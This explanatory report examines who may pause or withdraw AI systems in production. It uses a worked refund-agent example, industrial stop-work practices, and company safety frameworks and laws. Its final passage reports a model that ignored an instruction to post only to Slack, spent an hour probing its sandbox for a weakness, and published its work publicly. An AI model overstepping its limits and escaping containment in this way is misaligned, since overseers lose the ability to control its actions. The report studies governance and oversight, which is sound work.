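# Who can pause or withdraw an AI system in production

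## What it means to pause or withdraw an AI system

Pausing or withdrawing an AI system means taking it partly or wholly out of live use after it has begun handling real customers, patients or accounts. Companies and public bodies run many such systems, and some approve payments and change records without anyone checking each step. When one starts to cause harm, somebody has to decide whether to slow it, restore an earlier version, switch it off or remove it, but there is no settled view on who that should be.

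Suppose an online retailer has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software as well as writing replies.) One Saturday night, the agent starts refunding the wrong people. One customer complains about a broken kettle, and the money goes to a stranger's card. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work. It rents access to the agent's underlying model from a developer, the company that builds the model and serves it to others (a "provider" in EU law). The agent runs on a cloud company's servers.

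The incident is invented, but security agencies plan for similar ones. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, includes a scenario in which an organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts. An attacker breaks into a third-party scheduling component attached to the agent and uses it to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

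### Noticing, being able and being allowed

The first to notice the bad refunds might be a customer, a call-centre worker, or a monitoring program that alerts the on-call responder, the employee on duty who receives alerts and acts first. None of them can be sure at once, and some alerts are false positives, raised when nothing is wrong. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The log may not help much either, because wrong refunds would look much like the refund agent's normal work. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker works through a trusted purchasing agent, and the records look legitimate because the agent was entitled to do everything in them.

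If the call-centre worker is the one who notices the problem, she can't stop anything, because she has no login to the payment system. The gap between noticing a problem and being able to stop it is wider when the person works somewhere else. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a ControlAI campaign page in favour of shutdown powers, describes a developer who spots a serious fault in another company's system and needs hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them. ControlAI has an interest in making this sound bad, but the example is plausible, since a large company's engineers can be hard to reach on a weekend.

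The on-call engineer has the login and could stop the refunds in a minute, but the retailer's rules may reserve that decision for the head of customer operations, who is asleep. In this report, *pause authority* is the recognised right to order a stop without first asking someone else. A *kill switch* is any technical means of stopping a system quickly, and having one does not imply the right to use it. An engineer with a kill switch but no pause authority has to phone someone who has that authority, and an executive with the authority but no login has to phone someone who can operate the switch, while the agent keeps issuing refunds.

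Much public advice covers the ability to stop an AI system but not who has the authority to do it. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, as reported in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on agent activity at once. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security company, came closer to addressing authority in a comment on the same advice. He compared deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends, and said someone has to be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting". That would give the same person both the means and the authority to stop the agent. Parikh's company builds agents with such controls, so he is hardly neutral, but the problem of stopping an agent outside working hours is real.

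### The possible actions, and what each leaves running

Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, described a "kill switch" as one big switch that cuts every machine in a factory, and said that for AI it is more aspiration than reality (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred the phrase "an ecosystem of actions". For the refund agent there are at least six such actions, which differ mostly in what they leave running.

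| Action | What it does to the refund agent | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Caps the number or size of refunds per hour | The fault, at lower volume |
| Disable one function | Takes away the power to issue refunds | The chat, in which the agent may still promise refunds |
| Suspend an account | Blocks the login the agent uses to reach the payment system | The agent itself, and whatever it reaches through other logins |
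| Roll back | Returns the agent to an earlier version | The whole service, refunds included |
| Pause | Stops the agent for a time while staff examine the problem | Other agents, scheduled jobs and payments already on their way |
| Withdraw | Removes the agent from use with no set date of return | The same model in other products and at other companies |

A *graduated response* is a plan that moves from mild actions to severe ones as the trouble grows. Rollback is hard to place on that scale because its effect depends on the cause of the fault. It barely disrupts customers when the fault arrived with the latest update, but it doesn't fix a fault that lies elsewhere, such as in a corrupted table of card numbers or in the scheduling component from the agencies' scenario. The responder would need a view on the cause before choosing rollback, and she may not have one at ten o'clock on a Saturday.

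Suspending an account stops every system that uses it. If the refund agent shares a login with the retailer's stock system, blocking the login stops both. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advised firms to list their agents, give each workload its own identity on the cloud platform, and revoke that identity's access if the workload misbehaves. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, also a security company, recommended credentials that expire after a set time, so that an agent loses its access unless somebody renews it. Both men work in the security industry and may have a commercial interest in this advice. But without such measures, a retailer may be unable to stop one agent alone and have to choose between a very broad stop and none.

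None of the six actions cancels a payment that the agent has already sent. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article of October 2026, describes a similar case in which an agent has passed a payment instruction to another system and the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Similarly, halting further changes to customer records doesn't correct the wrong ones already made. The article also warns of a "quiet dashboard", where the agent has stopped and everyone relaxes while connected services continue to carry out its earlier instructions. The retailer may therefore need more than the right to stop the agent. Outgoing refunds have to be frozen in a different system, and the people entitled to do that may work in the finance department or at an outside payment company.

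A pause also affects customers who are owed a refund. The *fallback* is whatever processes refunds while the agent is stopped, whether staff working by hand or the older software that the agent replaced. If the retailer has no fallback, stopping the agent also stops refunds.

### Who holds the controls

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three co-authors, November 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the technical ways to stop an AI system into *intervention levels*. These range from the chips and buildings a system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, the parties that have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. An intervention owner need not be the developer or owner of the technology.

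Each level has narrow tools and broad ones. On the network, an owner can temporarily block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. In the data centre, an owner can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Broader actions affect more bystanders. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before anyone issues an order, somebody may have to establish where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

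Run the refund agent through those questions and the parties come apart quickly:

- The on-call responder can switch off the refund function, which is probably the narrowest stop that would work. She may not know what it costs the business.
- The executives know more about the cost, and probably have no login. They may have named an *incident commander*, the person in charge of the response to one incident whatever their ordinary rank, in which case a mid-level engineer could be giving instructions to a vice-president.
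- The retailer as a whole, the deployer, controls its own connections: the agent's access to customer records, to the payment system and to the model.
- The developer can cut the retailer off from the model, or withdraw the model from every customer it has. It has no easy way to tell a wrong refund from a right one.
- The cloud host can shut down the servers, with even less idea of what the agent was doing on them.
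- A government may be able to order some of the others to act. It seldom has a switch of its own.

Parties further from a fault tend to have less precise ways to stop it. The retailer answers to the customers whose money has gone astray, but if its responder sleeps through the alert, the next parties in line can stop the refunds only by stopping much else too. Responsibility is even less clear when the AI is embedded in software bought from a supplier. IT Brew asked whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to switch it off. A large firm may face that question many times. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot wrote, without giving a source, that a large firm typically has thousands of models, agents and outside services from many suppliers. He proposed revoking one system's access and leaving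 everything else running, but that also depends on knowing which supplier or team controls the access.

In one real case, one party ordered a withdrawal and another had to carry it out. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale. The order led to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The department could not block only foreign nationals itself, and apparently neither could Anthropic.

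In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. Cutting the power might not work anyway, since data centres in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power on site. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

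Designers can change where these controls sit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the links between chips among the measures for data centres. In Hall's article, Nitzberg describes a chip that stops unless it receives a message "from the authorities" every minute. Such chips would make an authority an intervention owner, because it could stop a system by withholding the message, whereas today it has to find a company and give it an order.

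### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models for download instead of keeping them only on servers with an identifiable operator. A model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and adequate hardware can run it without contacting the developer. The developer can take down the download page, publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but this doesn't change the files already on other people's machines. Gulf News makes the general point for businesses that a provider's control over its own service does not extend to copies other people operate. Withdrawing an open model therefore means, at most, ending official downloads and the developer's own hosted service.

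Attack software gives some idea of the scale. Autonomous offensive frameworks use teams of AI agents to probe computer networks for weaknesses. They began as legitimate testing tools, but criminals have adopted them, often in combination with open models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services running these frameworks on 8,105 host machines. The count doesn't show how many ran on downloaded weights. Some users instead buy access to a commercial model through illegal resellers, and the developer can still close those accounts. When the weights are local, only the machine's operator, or someone else with power over the machine or its connection, can stop the model.

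This limits recall but not every kind of stopping. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that shutting systems down on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do", while a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." If the retailer ran its refund agent on a downloaded model and its own machines, it could stop the agent without asking anyone, and could return to an older version even if the developer no longer supported it. But no developer could then cut the agent off if the retailer failed to act.

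### The rival answers

Knowing who can stop a system leaves open who should be allowed to. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that American lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when that is justified. People who have thought about the first of these give five main answers:

- Front-line staff should be free to stop the system themselves, because they are on duty and closest to the harm.
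- A senior officer or a committee should decide, because a stop can do damage across a business that no single responder can see.
- The organisation using the system should hold the switch, because it knows what depends on the system and answers to the people affected.
- The government should be able to order a shutdown, because a company that earns money from a system may be slow to turn it off.
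- An automatic trigger should do it, on conditions that people set beforehand, because a fast system can do a lot of harm while humans confer.

They part over four things:

- How much evidence should anyone need before stopping a system that may turn out to be working properly?
- Do people who have the authority to stop a system actually use it?
- When does stopping do more harm than carrying on?
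- What turns a right on paper into one that a tired engineer can use on a Saturday night?

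## The case for letting front-line staff stop the system

Front-line staff often see an AI system fail before their managers do. If they need permission to stop it, the harm continues while they wait for an answer.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent sends four wrong refunds a minute, averaging £40 each, and the on-call engineer needs 45 minutes to reach somebody who can approve a stop. By then the agent has sent 180 wrong refunds, worth £7,200, which the retailer has to recover from customers. Now suppose the engineer can stop refunds on her own authority, and she does so when nothing is wrong. If she takes 15 minutes to discover her mistake, 60 customers wait up to 15 minutes longer for their money. Even at £1 of lost goodwill per customer, the needless stop costs £60.

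The first minutes can also be the most expensive, because nobody has yet capped the refunds or warned the finance department, and other software may already be acting on the wrong records. A short pause is easy to undo. These are reasons to let staff pause a system or roll it back while somebody finds out what happened, but not to let a call-centre worker withdraw the agent for good. Car factories, oil and gas companies and software firms have given front-line staff similar rights for years.

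### Toyota's andon cord

An andon is a board of lamps that shows where on a production line there is a problem, and the andon cord is the rope that workers pull to light it. Toyota UK Magazine has described every employee as free to stop the line with it. In a comment under the article, a reader objected that Toyota's Kentucky plant describes the andon as an alert system and not a line stop. Mark Graban, a consultant who writes about factory management, sides with the reader in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). His account, which relies heavily on a handbook by Liker and Meier, goes roughly like this:

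1. A worker notices something wrong and pulls the cord.
2. An alarm sounds and a yellow light comes on, which tells the team leader where to go. The line keeps moving.
3. The team leader comes and helps. They have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line reaches the next "fixed position", the point at which workers have finished one full cycle of their task.
4. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
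5. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position.

Most pulls end at step four, without stopping the line. When the line does stop, only one segment stops at first. Small buffers between segments, which hold at most about ten minutes of work in total, keep the next segment supplied.

According to the Toyota booklet that Graban quotes in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the delay before the stop gives the supervisor time to fix the problem and keeps the work stations in step if the line does halt. Stopping people or software halfway through a task can also cause new mistakes. If the retailer cuts off its agent between sending a refund and recording it, nobody may be able to tell later whether the customer got the money. It would be safer to let the agent finish its current refund but not start another.

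Toyota expects workers to pull the cord even when they only suspect a problem, as Graban reported after a plant visit in Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012). Pulling it starts a countdown, and the line stops when the countdown ends unless somebody deals with the problem first, so a worker has slightly less power than the popular story suggests.

In an ordinary escalation procedure, work continues if the boss doesn't answer, whereas on Toyota's line it stops. The retailer could adopt Toyota's rule without buying any equipment. The engineer would phone the head of customer operations, and if he hadn't picked up within five minutes, she would switch off refunds.

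This approach depends on someone being available to respond when a worker calls. A Toyota team leader is supposed to be free to do so, and to spend quiet periods investigating the causes of earlier calls, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026). Liker and Meier advise factories not to let workers stop the line until they have people who can answer. Graban has seen hospitals ignore this, with a "stop the line" scheme for patient safety that sent reports to an email inbox or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail. Workers must also be able to reach the signal, which the call-centre worker with no login cannot do. Some Toyota stations now have buttons instead of cords, and Lean Blog (2014) cautions that the button must be within the worker's reach throughout the job.

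People may not use the equipment even when it is in place. Graban recalls a 2007 BBC story in which workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker told Graban that Ford had created team leaders to answer the calls, but that its finance department then said it would compare the plant with one that had no team leaders, and might abolish the job. These are second-hand figures for two plants that surely differed in other ways, but a thousandfold gap is hard to explain by higher quality at Ford.

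Graban's explanation is that pulling the cord causes the worker immediate trouble. A lamp lights up with her station number on it and a supervisor walks over. If she lets the defect go, the trouble comes later and probably affects someone else.

### Stop-work authority in hazardous industries

The equivalent in oil and gas, construction and similar industries is *stop-work authority*, a policy that any worker may halt a job, her own or a colleague's, if she thinks it unsafe. Employers often ask workers to sign a pledge to use it. The pledge makes stopping a duty as well as a right, and gives the employer a way to hold workers responsible after an accident, as Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) point out in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*

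SHRM, a human-resources association, describes a version in which a designated person restarts the work and the employer tells everyone affected what it has corrected. Managers then review the report. If the worker who called the stop still thinks the job is unsafe, she moves to another one without punishment. This authority is far from universal. In *Barriers of Occupational Safety Implementation in Infrastructure Projects*, a survey in the Gaza Strip, consultants and contractors both ranked the safety engineer's lack of power to stop work as the top management barrier to safety.

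Workers who have the right to stop work often don't use it. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study*, reported an online survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services. On average, respondents saw three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 1.2 of them, or about 39%. Yet 97% said company policy allowed them to stop unsafe work, according to a second write-up of the survey, EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011).

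About a quarter of respondents said they usually held back because they expected the other person to become defensive or angry, and a fifth because they thought stepping in would make no difference. Both beliefs had some basis in their experience. They reported that colleagues reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%, and that about one intervention in five failed to stop the unsafe act even temporarily. Discouragement by supervisors was not among the main reasons, which is somewhat at odds with Graban's emphasis on how the supervisor behaves.

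These are self-reports collected by the RAD Group, which sells training, so its conclusion that workers need better skills at intervening suits its business. Still, use of the right is probably low. A researcher interviewed in Safety+Health's *Safety voice* said several studies have found that more than half of employees keep quiet about safety concerns.

The survey asked about confronting a colleague. The most common deterrent it found, fear of causing offence, should be weaker when the problem is an AI agent that issues refunds, although the team that built the agent may be offended. The belief that speaking up is pointless carries over to AI more easily. A call-centre worker who reported three odd refunds last month and heard nothing back has little reason to report another.

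Havinga and colleagues found that workers at a water utility stopped work without fuss. One of the researchers spent three months there, and most of the evidence on stopping comes from shifts with six crews who repaired leaks and burst pipes. At least one job was stopped on more than half of the days observed. When a plumber worked alone, almost half the jobs went wholly or partly to another crew.

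The crews hardly thought of these as safety decisions. When they decided that a job needed a bigger team or different tools, they handed it back to the dispatch office with a note of what the next crew should bring, and nobody asked them to defend their judgement. The company's safety checklists had much less effect. All but one of the crews said that at least one checklist contained items they considered impossible, and they carried on regardless because any other crew would have met the same problem. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, for a job inside a railway corridor, and the operator had called it in without opening the checklist.

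These figures should not be compared with the 39%, because Havinga and colleagues counted every unfinished job as a stop, including those that a crew handed over because its shift was ending. The study does offer a reason why stopping was easy, which is that the crews knew somebody else would finish the job. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they kept going. This is consistent with the view that Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) reached in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, after ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, that whether people stop depends on their circumstances as well as their willingness.

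This is a more useful lesson for the retailer than another reminder to speak up. If staff can process refunds by hand on Sunday morning, the engineer who stops the agent is passing the work to them. If they can't, she has to choose between letting the agent issue wrong refunds and stopping refunds altogether.

### On-call engineers and the incident commander

Some software teams have borrowed Toyota's cord. *Andon Cords in Development Teams* (Ayers and Cohen, 2019) describes one team that tried it as a way to collaborate and finish work faster. But for live services, the closer equivalent is the on-call engineer who can roll back a release before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

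techopsguy's *Rollback First, Ask Questions Later*, a post on a personal blog, recalls one such incident. The author was three months into a new role and shadowing the engineer on duty when alerts began to report errors in a service that took in and indexed data. The engineer on duty warned the whole company in a chat channel. The author opened the error log to look for the root cause, and was still setting up a test environment when a principal engineer got the service working again, less than ten minutes into the incident.

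Large companies have tried to train engineers out of their instinct to find the fault first. O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, a chapter from a Google workbook, defines resolving an incident as reducing its impact or restoring the service to its previous condition. By that definition, an engineer can resolve an incident without understanding it. Rolling back a new release also helps test whether it caused the errors. If they stop, the release was probably to blame, and if they continue, the engineer has lost ten minutes and can look elsewhere.

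Engineers can sometimes learn what is wrong before they act. Google Cloud has called rollback a "fire extinguisher", but in the incident it describes, some engineers worked out how far the problem had spread while others traced it to a particular change in a release. A whole team may find the cause quickly, but an engineer working alone on a Saturday night is more likely to have to act before she knows it. She may also have no earlier version to return to if the developer has replaced the model behind the agent.

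Once several people are working on an incident, somebody has to direct them. Google's *Incident management guide* sets out a system based on the Incident Command System, the American standard for responding to emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. It has three main roles:

- The incident commander coordinates the whole response.
- The communications lead keeps everyone else informed.
- The operations lead is in charge of the technical work on the system.

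Stribblehill and Guliani (2015), in *Managing Incidents*, explain why one person shouldn't do all of this. Mary, the engineer in their example, is so busy changing the system to fix the technical problem that she can't think about how to limit the damage in the meantime. In the refund case, she would be reading logs when she should be switching off refunds. *Incident management best practices*, a guide from the software vendor incident.io, has a rule to prevent this. The commander never touches the keyboard, but decides what happens next and has other people do it.

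This arrangement leaves the decision with the people on duty but assigns it to one of them by name. That is an advantage over a policy that lets anyone stop work, because an engineer named on the rota can't easily assume that someone else will speak up. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions the bystander effect, in which people who notice a danger say nothing, often because they make that assumption.

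### Stopping one case or the whole system

Many people who work with AI can already stop it in individual cases. A driver can typically disengage her car's driver-assistance system by braking, without asking the manufacturer. A doctor can disregard a diagnostic tool's suggestion about a patient. A content moderator may be able to restore a post that an automatic filter took down.

None of these actions stops the system anywhere else. Other cars keep running the same software, and the diagnostic tool may make the same mistake about the next patient. An employer can grant these narrow rights at little risk because little else depends on a single case.

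Case-by-case stops can hide a general fault. If forty doctors each overrule the tool once in a week, each has dealt with only her own patient and has little reason to think the tool is broken. On Toyota's line, the team leader would hear about all the calls from one area and look for a common cause. A hospital would likewise need someone who sees every override and can suspend the tool across a ward.

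The retailer could divide the authority similarly. The call-centre worker would get a button that holds one refund and alerts the on-call engineer. The engineer could switch off the refund function for every customer, but neither could withdraw the agent.

### Partial knowledge, needless stops and sabotage

A worker who sees the harm may not know how far it extends or what else a shutdown would affect. The call-centre worker knows about one kettle. She can't tell whether the agent has made one mistake or a thousand, and she may not know that the stock system shares its login. That is a good reason not to give her a switch for the whole agent, but it's a weak reason to stop her from holding a single refund. The engineer's wider switch needs some protection too. Like Toyota with its buffers, the retailer could use a queue, so that the agent keeps accepting requests while the payments wait for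 someone to clear them. This would only work for a while, because customers will start to complain when their money doesn't arrive.

Needless stops are a more serious worry if pulls are frequent. Two thousand a week is about twelve an hour, even if a plant runs day and night. Toyota can handle that many because a team leader settles most of them within seconds. A retailer with one engineer on duty can't, and the alerts will exhaust her if its agent makes mistakes all day. Narrower remedies may help. Safety+Health reports advice to move a worker to other work if she remains uneasy after an investigation finds her job safe. Similarly, a clerk who distrusts the agent could handle her own customers' refunds while it keeps serving everyone else.

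A time limit also limits the disruption from a mistaken stop, but the retailer has to decide what happens when it expires. If the agent restarts automatically after 15 minutes, a real fault will resume if nobody has looked at it. Under a rule like Toyota's, refunds would stay off, and after 15 minutes the alert would go automatically to the engineer's manager, then to the manager's manager, until somebody took over the decision. Pressure to respond would keep the pause short, and a slow response could not restart a faulty agent.

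A stop button that staff can easily reach could also be misused by a resentful employee, or by an attacker who has stolen an employee's login. A thief, for example, might want to stop the system that screens payments for fraud. Limiting the scope of each stop reduces the harm such a person can do, as does a fallback that holds payments instead of approving them. The retailer would also want a record of who pressed the button, but this would work like the numbered lamp, which Graban says discourages honest workers. Honest workers would be more willing to press an anonymous button, but so would saboteurs. The better compromise is probably to record every stop by name and treat honest mistakes leniently.

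Front-line staff can't detect some harms from the cases they see. Suppose a bank's lending model turns down too many applicants from one district. Staff at each branch see a few refusals, all of which look ordinary. Only someone who compares the figures across branches would notice the pattern, and that person probably works at head office.

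## The case for reserving the decision to a senior officer or committee

The case for a senior decision-maker starts from the fact that staff at the bank's head office have information that a branch clerk has very little of. They can see the pattern in the bank's refusals. They also know, or can find out, what would happen if the lending model stopped: how many applications are in progress, which ones the bank has promised to answer by Friday, and whether it still employs enough loan officers to do the work by hand. The case is much stronger for large stops than for small ones.

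### What a large stop puts at risk

Suppose a developer serves one model to 5,000 businesses, and the engineer on duty learns that it has begun to give a few users dangerous advice about medicines. She could withdraw the model from everybody, but if one business in a hundred has no fallback, 50 would lose a service, and some might be clinics. The developer might also break its contracts with many of the others. An engineer can't judge all this from a log file. A senior officer can call the lawyers, ask the sales staff which customers are most exposed, and perhaps settle on a narrower measure, such as blocking questions about medicines until Monday.

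Somebody also has to answer for the decision afterwards. If anyone on the rota may withdraw a product, the company can blame the most junior person involved when the withdrawal goes badly, and engineers who expect this will hesitate. An officer whose job includes the decision can better defend it. She also has to answer for leaving a system running. If 200 employees could have stopped it and none did, it is hard to say which of them was responsible.

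A company can also place such an officer apart from the people whose bonuses depend on the product.

### Wallace's question

Joseph Wallace, who directs data and AI governance at Adobe, builds his argument on that last point in *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He asks who in an organisation has the authority to stop a model that is causing harm. In most companies, he claims, ethics officers and responsible-AI teams can only flag a problem and pass it upwards, while the power to stop the model belongs to somebody whose main job is to ship products and hit revenue targets. The registries and dashboards that companies buy for AI governance help them see a problem, but don't give anyone the power to act on it.

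Adobe gave every AI system a named owner and set up a central steering committee that reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team. The person who can refuse approval therefore doesn't work for the person who would benefit from it. Wallace would ask any company whether someone has the authority to stop a model, knows it is their job, and has the standing to do it when it upsets another team's plans.

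He offers no figures for "most companies" and no case in which Adobe's committee stopped anything, and as a head of governance he has an obvious interest in stronger governance departments. Corporate Compliance Insights reports some support for his view, from a survey of 230 American banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software. About 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The share for kill switches alone must be lower, and people can feel unprepared even when somebody is in charge. But banks are used to supervision, so one might have expected them to be better prepared than other industries.

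A separate reporting line has limits. The security organisation and the product team usually have the same chief executive, so a dispute that neither side will drop goes to the person most responsible for the company's revenue. Wallace also describes the Adobe committee as having "escalation authority", which sounds like a right to refer a problem to more senior management. That is weaker than the authority to pause a system or the explicit power to stop a deployment, the latter of which he recommends later in the same article.

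### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has put more of its decision structure in writing than most companies that use AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the work as follows:

- The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do.
- "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates, makes all final decisions and can accept whatever risk remains.
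- The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The advisory group can only advise. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, and the members serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI said explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI did not identify the group's members when it published the framework. It also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the board committee, and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. So within the company, only the directors can overrule the chief executive, and he doesn't sit on the committee that advises them on safety. That separation is meaningful, but part-time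 directors depend heavily on what the company tells them.

Most of the framework concerns whether to release a model. The advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Much less of the framework covers models that customers are already using. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the group handles the report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The framework gives nobody below leadership the right to stop anything. In the same edition, OpenAI prioritized continuous adversarial testing over safety drills, which seems an odd choice if a committee may have to act quickly.

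Most incidents also fall outside this process because of how the framework defines severe harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three kinds of capability that might cause harm on that scale, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that gave a few hundred people bad medical advice would probably never come before the Safety Advisory Group.

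OpenAI has a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan for such cases, which it summarises in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A report might come from automatic monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff assess how serious it is and notify the right internal teams, and response teams investigate and, if necessary, contain the incident. The summary doesn't identify the role that can order a model offline. For more on how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the decision rules in the *Preparedness Framework*. The full plan may well name somebody, but an outsider can't tell from these two documents who would withdraw a faulty product urgently outside working hours.

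OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group is not guaranteed a part in any given decision. These decisions still concern whether a model moves forward, and have little bearing on who can withdraw one.

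### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model, after staff reported on what it could do and how well its safeguards worked. If they wanted to go ahead, they first had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, so that both had a chance to object. In 2024 Anthropic had named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. The public therefore knew who held the job, but he had a founder's interest in the company's success.

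In that edition, Anthropic also promised to prepare procedures for restricting access to a deployed model in a safety emergency, and to run exercises on them. This is more than OpenAI's framework offers, but it leaves open who would give the order to use these procedures.

Anthropic replaced this edition in February 2026 with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge covered the development of new models, not products in use, but the change shows what senior people consider when they make such decisions.

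Google DeepMind gave the decision to committees. The February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* required a response plan for any model that came close to a dangerous capability, and corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to approve the plan. General release had to wait until the appropriate body judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After release, the company would keep the safety case up to date and might change the safeguards. As at OpenAI, most of the detail concerns the decision to release. A committee that meets to approve a launch may not be the right one to deal with a fault at two in the morning, and the framework does not provide for a duty officer to act in its place.

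### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and what internal governance practices ensure that staff carry it out. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

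Neither law requires a company to give any particular person the authority to stop a model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet California's requirements, and evidently believes it can meet them by describing a process without saying who may halt a deployment.

Publishing the rules may still give them some force, because under SB 53 a company can break the law by breaking its own framework. In the first public dispute about this, in February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated both the law and its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. If the watchdog's approach works, a company that wrote down who can stop its models could face legal trouble for ignoring that person,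 though it might also prefer to write less down.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI already had such a committee, so the external auditor is probably the bigger change for that company.

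ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will see flagged behaviour and "intervention records" as well as unreleased models. With such records, an auditor might work out who stopped what, how quickly, and how often somebody senior refused. But an evaluator who finds a fault still has to persuade OpenAI to act on it.

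### Two pauses that companies ordered themselves

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such pause. OpenAI had given some employees monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the sealed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then published its work.

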